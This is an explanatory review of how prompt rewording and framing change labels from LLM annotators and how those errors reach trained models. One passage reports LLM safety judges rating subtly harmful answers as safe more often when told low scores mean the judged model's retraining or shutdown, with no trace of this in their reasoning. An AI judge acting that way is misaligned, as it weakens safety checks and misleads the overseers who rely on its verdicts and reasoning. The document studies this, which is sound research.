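# How prompt framing changes the labels LLM annotators give, and how the errors reach models trained on those labels

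## What an LLM annotator does and where its labels go

Annotation means attaching a category or score to each text in a collection. A political scientist may want to know which of 50,000 tweets oppose a law, and a company that runs a forum may want to know which posts are abusive. Until a few years ago, the annotator was nearly always a person, either a research assistant or a crowd worker on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of this work. An LLM annotator receives a text with written instructions and returns a label. Changing the instructions can change the label, sometimes even when the change should make no difference. Any resulting errors pass to whoever uses the labels, including developers who train other AI models on them.

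Human annotators work from a codebook of written definitions, rules and examples that tell them when each label applies. The codebook behind *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), for instance, turned a platform's policy into three exclusive categories (hate, offensive, neutral), and three native speakers labelled every tweet independently. People disagree about hate speech, so researchers often collect several labels per text and use the majority as the reference label against which they check other labels. The reference label is still a human judgment, and the way researchers build it affects how good an LLM looks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreement between LLMs and people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give), rose by 0.08 on average when the majority vote of three coders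 replaced the single coders as the standard. The texts, codebooks and LLM labels were the same in both comparisons.

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) helped make LLM annotation popular with an early result in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*. They gave crowd workers and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo the same codebook they had written for their research assistants, to label 6,183 tweets and news articles. The model's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers' on average, and its labels cost less than a third of a US cent each, about thirty times less than the crowd workers' labels. Accuracy here means agreement with trained annotators on texts where both trained annotators gave the same label, so the comparison leaves out many of the texts that people find hard. The model's accuracy in labeling tweets as relevant or irrelevant also varied,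 from 83% for tweets by members of the US Congress to 59% for a fresh sample of tweets about content moderation.

That model is long out of date, but the practice has spread. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, reviewed 93 papers on LLM annotation in the social sciences and found that 85 recommend it, at least under some conditions. Of those 85, 48 do not address validating the model.

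### From prompt to label

The labelling prompt is everything the annotator receives apart from the text to be labelled. Here is a short one for hate speech:

> Decide whether the tweet below contains hate speech.
> Hate speech is language that expresses hatred of a group, or that demeans people for belonging to one.
> Answer HS if the tweet contains hate speech and NH if it does not.
> Example: "My landlord is an idiot." → NH
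> Give only the label.

The prompt states the task, then gives a definition, the label codes, a worked example and the output format. The definition, codes and example form a three-line codebook. The prompt is similar to, but simpler than, one that Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) used in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* to have seven LLMs label 3,000 tweets. They kept the definitions constant and varied whether the model labelled offensive language and hate speech together or separately, whether it received tweets singly or in batches of six, and whether it also had to state its confidence. Across the 84 combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Part of that spread comes from the choice of model, since the averages for individual models ranged from 18.6% to 39.8%.

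How does a prompt become a label? Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, set out the steps. The instructions, the text and the list of permitted labels form one long sequence, $s$, which software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). From this sequence the model computes a score $z_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

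$$p(t \mid s) = \frac{\exp(z_t/T)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(z_{t'}/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. When $T$ is near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token. Models that write out reasoning before they answer generate that reasoning token by token in the same way, and the label then depends on it too.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each label is a single token and that $T$ is 1. What matters then is the gap between the score for HS and the score for NH. Take a post where HS leads by 0.1. Counting only these two tokens, HS has a probability of 52.5%. If a small change to the prompt shifts the gap by 0.2 in favour of NH, the probability of HS falls to 47.5% and the most probable label flips. The same shift on a post where HS leads by 4 moves the probability from 98.2% to 97.8%, and nobody who looks only at the label will notice. (A real change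 of prompt shifts different posts by different amounts, which makes matters worse.)

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) offers one explanation for why a harmless rewording can shift the scores. If a model's internal states for prompts with the same meaning were tightly clustered, its final probabilities would barely differ between those prompts. The paper's analysis found no such clustering across the layers of several models, which leaves a high upper bound on how much the probabilities can differ between two equivalent prompts. An upper bound shows only that large differences are possible, so experiments are needed to measure how often they occur.

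Decent evidence suggests that flips are concentrated near the boundary. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) added typing errors to French test questions and removed accents, then sorted the originally correct answers by the margin between the two most probable options. In all six models they tested, the quarter of answers with the smallest margins flipped most. Because they edited the questions and not the instructions, this is only indirect evidence about prompts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) gives more direct evidence. Yorke used GPT-4.1 as an LLM judge, meaning an LLM annotator that scores or compares answers written by models, and placed its verdicts on a scale where 0 is a tie and 2 is a strong preference. When Yorke switched to criteria that put accuracy first, the cases whose outcome changed had originally been 0.69 from a tie on average,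 compared with 1.05 for the cases whose outcome stayed the same.

Yorke also reran the judge at temperature zero with nothing changed, and 21.2% of the outcomes still differed. The rate was 43.4% among exact ties and about 5% among the clearest preferences. Anyone who runs two prompts once each and counts the differences will therefore mistake some of this run-to-run variation for an effect of wording.

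A label alone doesn't show how close the decision was, so some researchers also keep the probabilities behind it. In *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025), the model answers with a single token, 0 or 1, and the text goes to a person if that token's probability is too low. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) argues for carrying the probabilities of all categories into the later statistical analysis.

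### Rewording, framing, and order or anchors

Rewording a prompt changes its words but keeps its meaning. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) includes an example from a task that sorts questions into six types. The instruction in one prompt is to classify questions by answer type, and in another it is to identify the kind of information requested. Label changes between two such prompts are called paraphrase sensitivity. There is no reason to expect these changes to go in one direction. In hate speech labeling, for example, some posts may gain the hateful label while others lose it, and the total may hardly change.

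A framing effect pushes labels in one direction because of how the task or text is presented, even though the substance is unchanged. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) wrote a neutral prompt, which describes the job as labelling social-media text for a research dataset, and a safety-framed prompt, which casts the model as a responsible assistant being evaluated for its alignment with human values. Both require exactly one label from the same list. The safety framing might plausibly make the model quicker to label a post hateful, but this needs testing.

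Prompt writers can reorder the options or add an anchor without changing the wording of the task, for example by listing NH before HS or by including the label that an earlier annotator gave. Position bias is a preference for an option because of its place in the list, and anchoring is a shift towards a number or label shown beforehand. An option's place in the list carries no information about the tweet, but an earlier label might, so moving towards that label is sensible if the earlier annotator was good. The shift is an error when the earlier label is wrong or random, and a fair experiment has to control for this.

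All of these comparisons assume that the question has stayed the same. If a researcher rewrites the definition so that insults aimed at the police count as hate speech, the labels should change. For many rewordings, it is unclear whether the question has changed, a problem psychologists and survey researchers were already studying decades ago.

### Wording effects in people

The best-known case comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one group of 152, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain rather than take a one-third chance of saving all 600. In a second group of 155, who saw the options in terms of deaths, only 22% chose the same certain option, now described as 400 people dying.

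The classic pair of words in surveys is "forbid" and "allow". Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* describes an experiment, published in 1941, in which Donald Rugg split a sample of Americans in two and asked each half about public speeches against democracy, using one of the words. In one half, 75% would not allow the speeches, but in the other only 54% would forbid them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran their own experiments with the two words in the 1970s and reported them in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). One explanation for the gap is that the questions are not exact opposites, because "forbid" is harsher and "allow" may hint at approval. If so, part of the gap is a reasonable response to a slightly different question. Frankovic, who directed surveys at CBS News, adds that gaps this large are unusual. In 1989, 34% of Americans would forbid a speech by an admitted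 communist and 35% would not allow it.

Studies of human annotators are a good guide to what an experimenter should vary, but they poorly predict which way LLM labels will shift. Reiter and colleagues compared LLM labels with those people had already given the same 3,000 tweets under five versions of the task. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech varied with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across the human versions and 5.1 points across the six LLM designs that did not request a confidence score. The ratio is rough because the versions for people and models were not identical. Judging offensive language and hate speech together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points, but raised the models' share by 2.7 points when the question about offensive language came first.

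### Four destinations

Researchers use some labels to calculate statistics, such as the percentage of posts that are hateful, or to compare two groups. Baumann and colleagues show that wrong labels can reverse such findings.

Other labels are used to train a classifier, a smaller and cheaper model that learns to reproduce them and then labels millions of texts. Safety classifiers, which block harmful requests or answers, are one example.

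An LLM judge compares two answers to the same request and records which is better. This record is an AI preference label. A reward model learns from many such labels to score answers, and its scores then guide the training of a language model. Yorke points out that a steady average is not enough for this use, because each individual verdict becomes a training example. Rerunning the judge moved its overall score by only about one point, but this was because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

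The last destination is a filter for pretraining text, the large body of writing from which a language model first learns. Labels for a sample of web pages help determine which pages are kept, and developers have described using AI labels this way in published accounts of their training data. Any model trained on another model's labels is a student model. A language model pretrained on filtered text may be trained only on the text that was kept, not on the labels themselves.

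### Two prompts and 10,000 posts

In a hypothetical example, a forum has 10,000 posts, and the reference labels mark 1,000 of them as hateful. One LLM labels every post twice, once with prompt A and once with prompt B.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 800 | 950 |
| Hateful posts missed | 200 | 50 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 180 | 900 |
| Harmless posts passed | 8,820 | 8,100 |
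| **All posts flagged** | **980** | **1,850** |
| False benign rate | 20% | 5% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 10% |
| Estimated prevalence | 9.8% | 18.5% |
| Agreement with reference labels | 96.2% | 90.5% |

The false benign rate is the share of truly harmful texts that the annotator labels harmless (200 of 1,000 under prompt A). The false alarm rate is the share of truly harmless texts that it labels harmful (180 of 9,000 under prompt A). Kotte uses the same two rates. The rates have different denominators. Prompt B's false alarm rate is only 10%, but that is 10% of 9,000 harmless posts, so nearly half of the posts it flags are harmless.

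Prevalence is the share of texts that truly belong to a category, here 10%. If $p$ is the true prevalence, the annotator's estimate is

$$\hat{p} = p\,(1 - \text{false benign rate}) + (1 - p)\,(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Prompt A's estimate of 9.8% is almost exactly right, but only by luck, because its 200 missed posts and 180 false alarms nearly cancel. Kotte found a real case of this. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, correctly estimated the share of hate speech in a set of tweets at 43.0%, even though it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the others. Whether the errors cancel depends on how common hateful posts are. On a forum where only 1% of posts are hateful, prompt A with the same two error rates would report 2.8%, nearly three times the true share.

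Agreement is the share of texts on which two sets of labels match. When one label is rare, even a poor annotator can have high agreement. An annotator that called every post harmless would agree with the reference labels on 90% of posts, half a percentage point less than prompt B, but would find no hate speech. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by its maximum possible value. Kappa is 0.79 for prompt A, 0.62 for prompt B and 0 for the annotator that calls everything harmless.

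The two prompts' labels can also be compared with each other, without reference labels. Based on the totals alone, they differ on at least 870 posts (the difference between the totals) and at most 1,330, depending on whether the errors fall on the same posts.

Labelling more posts would not correct prompt B's estimate. On 100,000 posts from the same forum, the estimate would again be 18.5%, with a narrower margin of error. Suppose the prompt's false alarms are mainly posts that quote an insult in order to object to it. This error is systematic because it depends on a feature of the text. Ten more runs of the same prompt would mostly flag the same posts, and a majority vote over those runs would leave them flagged.

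## Experiments that reword the prompt and keep its meaning

The simplest test of a labelling prompt is to word it several ways without changing its meaning, give each version to the same model with the same texts, and compare the labels. Any difference beyond run-to-run variation comes from the wording. Some researchers found that rewording can change more than a quarter of the labels, while others, who used newer models and much longer prompts, found almost no effect on accuracy. These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because labels can change while accuracy stays the same.

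### Twenty versions of one instruction

In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Jingyuan Liu wrote 20 prompts, ten short and formal and ten conversational, for a task that sorts 500 questions by the type of answer they call for: a number, a location, a person, a description, an entity or an abbreviation. Liu kept the formatting identical because Sclar, Choi and colleagues had found in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) that casing, spacing and separators alone could move accuracy from 0.036 to 0.804. The annotators were OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, both at temperature zero.

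Liu treats each prompt as if it were a separate coder, and calls the stability of the labels across prompts inter-prompt reliability. The pairwise agreement rate (PAR) is the ordinary agreement between the labels from two prompts, $p_i$ and $p_j$, over $N$ texts:

$$\mathrm{PAR}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(p_i(x) = p_j(x)\big)$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the two labels match and 0 when they don't. Twenty prompts make 190 pairs. The mean of the 190 rates measures overall consistency, and their standard deviation measures how much the rate varies between pairs. Neither measure requires reference labels, but Liu had them and also scored each prompt against them. In the table, the scores for question types are plain accuracy, and those for a second task, fact-checking, give partial credit for near misses.

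| Task and model | Mean score | Standard deviation | Worst prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types, GPT-4o mini | 0.718 | 0.068 | 0.546 | 0.808 |
| Question types, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.578 | 0.097 | 0.392 | 0.756 |
| Fact-checking, GPT-4o mini | 0.763 | 0.004 | 0.755 | 0.770 |
| Fact-checking, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.709 | 0.006 | 0.692 | 0.721 |

GPT-4o mini's best prompt for question types tells it to examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer the question expects. Its worst asks what kind of answer people expect if they ask the question. A researcher could easily have written either. The model got 404 of the 500 questions right with the first prompt and 273 with the second, so it must have labeled at least 131 questions differently. Across all pairs of prompts, its mean agreement was about 0.71. Some of that disagreement may be the run-to-run variation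 that Yorke found at temperature zero, but random flips on 500 questions would move accuracy by only a point or two, and the gap between these prompts is 26 points. The conversational style doesn't explain the gap either. Conversational prompts did slightly worse on average (0.699 against 0.737), but the prompts within each style differed by more than that.

The fact-checking results look far steadier, though much of the steadiness comes from the scoring. The models rated 1,200 statements from PolitiFact, a site whose scale has six steps from "true" to "pants on fire". Liu suggests that the models' stored knowledge anchors their answers, so wording affects them less. But if the six labels are evenly spaced, two prompts that produce neighbouring labels count as 80% in agreement. When Liu counted only identical labels, pairs of prompts agreed on between 46% and 71% of the statements, so rewording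 still changed many labels. That is no better than GPT-4o mini's average on question types, although the agreement rates did vary less from pair to pair than they did there.

One person wrote all 20 prompts for each task. Liu points out that several researchers with different habits would probably have produced more varied wordings and more disagreement.

### Synonyms, grammar and length

Camuffo and colleagues tested which kinds of rewording matter. They asked an LLM, in the role of an investor, which of two business models was more likely to succeed, then reworded the question in four ways, with 20 draws for each wording. Using synonyms changed the result by 3.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Nominalisation, which turns verbs into nouns ("succeed" into "success"), changed it by 16.5 points. The version with restructured clauses differed from the other wordings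 by 8.4 to 28.1 points.

For comparison, the same researchers also changed the question itself, asking which business model was better written. This moved the result by 12.7 points, less than nominalisation did, even though nominalisation changes only the grammar and few people would think to report it.

The experiment uses only one pair of descriptions, though, so it measures how far the choice on a single item moves, not how many labels in a collection would flip. When Camuffo and colleagues sent GPT-4o an identical prompt 100 times, the probability of choosing the first business model still ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. Averaging 20 draws smooths out much of this variation, and the differences for grammar are well beyond chance, but a researcher who ran each wording once could easily have ranked the wordings wrongly.

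Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Prompt?*, ran a much larger study, with four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Falcon 7B) and four tasks: toxicity, sentiment, the stance of replies to rumours, and the framing of news headlines. They varied whether the prompt contained definitions, whether it asked for a label or a numerical score, whether it asked for an explanation, and whether it was long or concise. The change in length is the closest to pure rewording. GPT-3 cut each prompt to about half its length, and the researchers checked by hand that every short version kept all the information.

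An earlier version of the study, *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024), has detailed tables for the three models other than GPT-4o, based on 362,928 labels. The tables separate accuracy from compliance, which means that the output contains exactly one label from the list (or, for scores, numbers that add up to 1). With concise prompts, PaLM 2's compliance fell from 96% to 74% on sentiment but rose from 74% to 97% on rumours. GPT-3.5 complied about equally often either way, but its accuracy fell by 4.2 points on toxicity, 3.4 on rumours and 5.5 on headlines, and rose by 3.5 on sentiment. Shortening the prompt therefore had no consistent effect. The accuracy figures cover only compliant outputs, so rewording a prompt can also change which texts stay in the dataset.

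Asking for an explanation had a larger effect. GPT-3.5 called 19.7% of movie reviews neutral without the request and 54.4% with it, while human raters had called 17.6% neutral. Anyone measuring opinion with the second set of labels would have concluded that most reviews were neutral. But the request also gives the model a second task, so it is not strictly a rewording and may affect the labels differently.

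### Full codebooks as prompts

Most of these models are small, and all of them are now old. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, repeated the exercise on newer ones: OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, and two Qwen 3.5 models from Alibaba with 397 billion and 9 billion parameters. They sent about 703,000 requests over two weeks in March and April 2026.

Çelebi and Penczynski took their prompts from three codebooks in experimental economics. One sorts players' chat messages into promises and empty talk. The other two grade messages by how many steps of strategic reasoning they show, a technical idea from game theory. They used each codebook in two forms, the full text of 1,000 to 1,500 words and a minimal version with a one-line description of the categories, and made the same changes of presentation to both. They changed the formatting by replacing headings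 and bullet points with plainer layouts. They changed the framing by adding or removing a sentence naming the task and a line giving the model a professional role. They also reworded the prompts by translating them into Turkish or German and back.

They judged each change by its effect on accuracy. Since studies that rerun an identical prompt find that 8 to 12% of labels change anyway, they used McNemar's test, which compares two prompts on the same texts. If $b$ texts are right only under the first prompt and $c$ only under the second, the usual form of the statistic is

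$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A difference counted as significant only if chance would produce one that large less than once in a thousand times. The table gives the number of comparisons that met this threshold.

| Model | Formatting, minimal prompt (of 12) | Formatting, full codebook (of 12) | Framing, minimal prompt (of 9) | Framing, full codebook (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
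| GPT 5.4-nano | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Across all four models, 30 of 84 changes mattered with the minimal prompts and 6 of 84 with the full codebooks. Translating the prompt into another language and back changed accuracy by less than one point in every model when the prompt had no worked examples. With examples, the smaller models' accuracy sometimes changed, but in no consistent direction.

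Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that changes of formatting, framing and wording have no significant effect on GPT 5.4 and marginal effects on GPT 5.4-nano, while the Qwen models show some sensitivity. Their counts don't fully fit that conclusion. With full codebooks, GPT 5.4 shows four significant effects, more than any other model. Three of them come from the sentence that names the task (as a "public goods game", for example), which raised accuracy by about three points each time. That sentence may be better classed as information than as presentation. With minimal prompts, 7 of 21 changes affected GPT 5.4, about the same share as for the large Qwen model.

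This result is weaker evidence of stable labels than it looks, for two reasons. The first is that McNemar's test misses label changes that cancel out in accuracy. Suppose a rewording turned 150 correct labels wrong and 150 wrong labels right among the 1,494 messages in the promise task. Accuracy would stay the same and McNemar's statistic would be zero, but a fifth of the labels would have changed. Liu's agreement rate would have shown these changes. They matter when the labels are used as training examples, and also in comparisons between groups if they are more common in some groups than in others.

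Second, Çelebi and Penczynski, like Gilardi and colleagues, measured accuracy only on texts where two human annotators had agreed. In the promise task, the annotators' agreement before they resolved their differences was modest (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48), so the exclusion probably removed many of the borderline messages whose labels change most easily.

### Does a vague prompt explain the sensitivity?

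Çelebi and Penczynski also argue that the literature conflicts because the studies that find large effects of wording use underspecified prompts, small models, or both. An underspecified prompt leaves out information the model needs to apply the categories. The model therefore guesses from cues in the wording, and its guess changes when those cues do.

Their own experiment is good evidence for the part about prompts, because it tested the same changes of presentation on the same models, both with little information and with a lot. It also shows why the amount of information needed depends on the task. On one of the strategic reasoning tasks, the full codebook without examples raised GPT 5.4's accuracy from 47.4% to 81.3%. On promises, the codebook made hardly any difference (73.2% and 74.2%), presumably because the model already knew what a promise is.

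*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compares ten bare prompts with ten that state the task and list the labels, using Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. A bare prompt might consist of a film review followed by the word "Sentiment:". After such a prompt, the label words often had tiny probabilities, because other continuations, such as more text about the film, were likelier. In those cases, which label had the highest probability was almost random.

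On multiple-choice exam questions, stating the task cut the standard deviation of Llama 3.1's accuracy across prompts from 14.4 points to 0.6, and on film reviews from 7.3 to 4.3. For the smaller Llama 3.2, it raised the standard deviation on the same reviews from 5.1 to 11.9 and lowered accuracy. When sorting news by topic, all the base models (which haven't been trained to follow instructions) did worse with prompts that stated the task. Switching to instruction-trained versions helped, as did adding two worked examples per category. So vague prompts account for a good part of the sensitivity in these models, but briefly stating the task doesn't reliably reduce it.

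Label definitions may also explain the contrast between Liu's two tasks, since the fact-checking prompts define each label and the question-type prompts only list the six labels. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the idea that stored knowledge anchored the labels, because the tasks differ in both respects. Neither explanation fits well with exact agreement as low as 46%.

*Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026) reports results that are harder for the explanation to account for. Six downloadable models, with 20 to 72 billion parameters, were given the definitions and examples from political science codebooks. The prompt then gained either an opening line telling the model it was an expert political scientist or a closing passage telling it to reason step by step. Neither addition contains information about the categories, so neither should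 matter much with a decent codebook. Neither did on average across the models, but individual results were erratic. The expert line cut Llama 3.1 70B's F1 score from 0.57 to 0.23 on a task about how near or distant politicians make climate change seem. (F1 combines the share of a category's texts that the annotator finds with the share of its labels for that category that are right. A perfect score is 1.) The step-by-step passage cut DeepSeek R1 70B's score from 0.71 to 0.47 on a task about the tone of economic news.

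These two numbers are uncertain because McLaren and colleagues ran each condition once, with some randomness in the output. In the climate task, only about 112 of 1,037 sentences reach the second of three steps and about 45 reach the third, so a few labels can change the score substantially. The economic news result is more reliable because it comes from 420 texts in two fairly balanced categories. But both changes add to the prompt rather than paraphrase it, and adding a role can also change the criterion. When Camuffo and colleagues replaced the investor role with an environmental activist, the choice between their two business models moved by 69 points. McLaren and colleagues therefore show that models of this size can be sensitive to changes around a codebook, but not that rewording the codebook itself would have the same effect.

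Adding information to the prompt can also make results worse. In the tables from Atreja and colleagues, definitions raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on news headlines from 53% to 68%, but PaLM 2 already refused many of the headlines, and with definitions its compliance fell from 40% to under 1%. Çelebi and Penczynski found that their smaller models sometimes did better with less context.

If vagueness alone caused the instability, strong models given short prompts should be unstable too. While checking their own method in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) added one line, a request for a confidence score from 0 to 100, to short published prompts for labeling implicit hate speech, stance and the structure of online discussions. Across 48 combinations of model and task, including recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google,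 accuracy moved up or down by a median of 1.7 points. The effect is small, but the added line left the task description unchanged, and the figure again measures accuracy rather than changes in individual labels.

People also disagree more when the instructions are vague. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, clarifying an underspecified codebook reduced disagreement among human coders and among the more capable LLMs. The LLMs also disagreed with each other most on the texts that people disagreed about. Some apparent sensitivity to wording therefore comes from poorly defined categories, and clearer definitions would help any annotator.

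The evidence supports the explanation as a tendency. Fuller instructions make accuracy depend less on presentation, at least for capable models. The explanation is hard to test as a complete account, because "underspecified" and "small" can both be defined loosely. Çelebi and Penczynski's minimal prompts would count as well specified by Pecher and colleagues' standard, yet 30 of 84 changes still mattered. They also regard a model with 397 billion parameters as not yet large enough for full robustness. They propose stability under rewording as the sign that a prompt contains enough information. That is a reasonable practical check, but if stability defines a well-specified prompt, then no well-specified prompt can be unstable. A fair test has to measure a prompt's information separately from its stability, as their comparison of full and minimal codebooks does.

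It also has to cover more varied text, such as tweets and parliamentary speeches. Çelebi and Penczynski describe their setting as a best case because players write short messages within fixed rules and the codebooks rest on a formal theory. Many codebooks for tweets and speeches are closer to the minimal version.

### Agreement between wordings and correct labels

Comparing prompts with each other does yield some information about error, even without reference labels. If two prompts give a text different labels, at most one of them is right. The two error rates must therefore add up to at least the rate of disagreement, and averaging over all pairs of prompts gives

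$$\text{mean error rate} \geq \frac{1 - \text{mean PAR}}{2}$$

For GPT-4o mini on question types, a mean agreement of 0.71 between prompts implies a mean error rate of at least 14.5%. The actual rate was 28.2%. The gap is wider on fact-checking, where about 70% of the labels were wrong. Two prompts that agree on 71% of the statements must have a mean error rate of at least 14.5%, and two that agree on 46% must have one of at least 27%. The prompts shared many mistakes, which comparing their labels could not reveal. A majority vote across prompts, which Liu recommends for steadier labels, would have kept those mistakes.

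Agreement between prompts also doesn't show which prompt is better. One of Liu's formal wordings had low accuracy, yet its labels matched another prompt's on as many as 71% of the questions. A researcher needs reference labels to choose between wordings, and needs to hold some of them out while adjusting the prompt. McLaren and colleagues warn that a prompt adjusted until it scores well on one sample may only be fitted to that sample.

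The inequality holds only if both prompts have the same meaning. If "likely to succeed" and "likelihood of success" differ slightly in meaning, both labels can be right, and the researcher has to decide which meaning the study was supposed to use and write it into the codebook.

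## Experiments in which framing pushes labels in one direction

A frame that pushes labels in one direction shifts the total more than the same number of flips in both directions, which tend to cancel. If a frame leads an LLM to label 1,000 more posts out of 10,000 as hateful, the share labelled hateful rises by ten percentage points. Random flips can also distort the total. When 10% of posts are hateful and 5% of labels flip at random, the estimate rises to 14%, because there are more harmless posts to flip. A majority vote over several runs removes most of that error if the flips are independent, but it doesn't correct the effect of a frame that all the runs share.

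### Four frames for the same tweets

Kotte tested four prompt frames on three open models, Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters and run at temperature zero. The models labelled six sets of tweets for hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. Besides the neutral and safety-framed prompts, Kotte wrote a depersonalised prompt and a reasoning prompt. The depersonalised prompt tells the model that it is a deterministic text-classification function and should offer no opinions. The reasoning prompt lets the model reason briefly before giving the label.

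The table shows the percentage of 500 tweets that each model labelled as hate speech. The reference labels put it at 43.0%.

| Frame | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 43.0 | 75.2 | 70.6 |
| Safety | 40.4 | 70.0 | 68.6 |
| Depersonalised | 36.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Reasoning | 47.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 |

The safety frame lowered the share labelled hateful in all three models, by between 2.0 and 5.2 points, although one might expect a prompt about avoiding harm to raise it. It is doubtful that the safety language caused the drop, because the depersonalised prompt contains no such language and lowered the share by more in every model. Eight of the nine changes away from the neutral prompt lowered the share, so the neutral wording may itself produce an unusually high number of hateful labels. Kotte wrote only one version of each frame, so the effect of a frame cannot be separated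 from ordinary paraphrase sensitivity.

The second table gives the percentage of 280 tweets that each model labelled as opposing abortion. The reference figure is 67.5%.

| Frame | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 27.9 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Safety | 25.0 | 37.1 | 46.1 |
| Depersonalised | 28.2 | 38.2 | 47.1 |
| Reasoning | 29.6 | 53.9 | 40.7 |

All twelve estimates are too low, by 14 to 43 points. The models shifted tweets from "against" towards "none", a pattern Kotte calls neutrality bias. The safety frame lowered Mistral's estimate from 43.9% to 37.1%, further from the reference, but raised Qwen's by 2.2 points. A researcher using Mistral could have reported between 37% and 54% opposition, depending on which of four reasonable prompts they chose.

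The choice of model mattered more than the choice of frame. Under the same frame, the three models' estimates of hate speech lie 21 to 32 points apart, while changing the frame moves any one model's estimate by 3 to 10 points across the four frames. The difference is smaller for abortion, where estimates vary by 16 to 24 points between models and 5 to 17 between frames. The direction of error also depends on the task. With the neutral prompt, Zephyr missed 72.9% of offensive tweets and raised almost no false alarms, whereas Mistral flagged 60.4% of the tweets that were not hate speech. Assuming that LLMs are generally too strict or too lenient would therefore not correct these totals.

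Under the neutral prompt, Zephyr's estimate for hate speech matched the reference figure only because 68 missed tweets and 68 false alarms cancelled out. Under the reasoning prompt, the false benign rate fell from 31.6% to 20.2%, and the total implies that the false alarm rate also fell slightly, to about 22%. The estimate was nevertheless four percentage points too high because the errors no longer balanced. Choosing between the prompts by their totals would therefore favor the neutral prompt, even though it produced more errors of both kinds.

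Kotte worked alone, with small models that were already old in 2026, and the abortion result covers only one topic. The safety frame changed Qwen's hate-speech total by ten tweets, and Kotte gives no confidence intervals. The errors of 20 to 40 points are too large to be sampling noise, but they also appear under the neutral prompt, so framing did not cause most of them. They are also weak evidence about larger models, since Çelebi and Penczynski found that framing had few effects on accuracy when such models had full codebooks.

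### A sentence about consequences

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested a narrower frame on larger models. Three judges with 32 to 671 billion parameters rated the same 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe. In three of the four conditions, the researchers added one sentence to the prompt, telling the judges either that low scores would lead to the retraining or permanent shutdown of the model that wrote the answers, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

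The clearest effect was on subtly harmful answers to prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. With each of the three sentences, all three judges rated fewer of these answers unsafe, and the share fell by 2.3 to 9.8 percentage points. The largest drop was for a version of DeepSeek-R1, which rated 33.1% of the answers unsafe without the sentence and 23.3% with it. The sentence about release to millions of users also lowered the share, even though it gives a judge a reason to be strict. On openly harmful answers, the changes ranged from a fall of 5.3 points to a rise of 2.7.

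Across all the benchmarks, 58 of 72 comparisons showed either more leniency or no change, which Gupta and colleagues report is far more than chance would produce. Their test counts "no change" as leniency and treats the comparisons as independent, but each judge's three framed results share a single baseline. If that baseline happened to be strict, all three differences would be negative. Kotte's design has the same weakness, and using several neutral wordings would have fixed it in both studies.

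Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces for words about retraining, shutdown, release or stakes in general, and found none that mentioned the consequences. Reading the traces would therefore not have revealed that the framing affected the labels.

### Who is said to have written the text

Annotators often see information about a text's source, such as the party of the politician who made a statement. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) used LLMs to repeat an experiment in which human coders had labelled political statements positive, negative or neutral with the party name shown. The name shifted the human coders' labels only for extreme parties, but it shifted the LLMs' labels for centre-left and centre-right parties as well. Some of this may be reasonable, because a vague promise to "change" immigration policy means different things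 from different parties. A codebook therefore needs an instruction on whether annotators should take the party into account.

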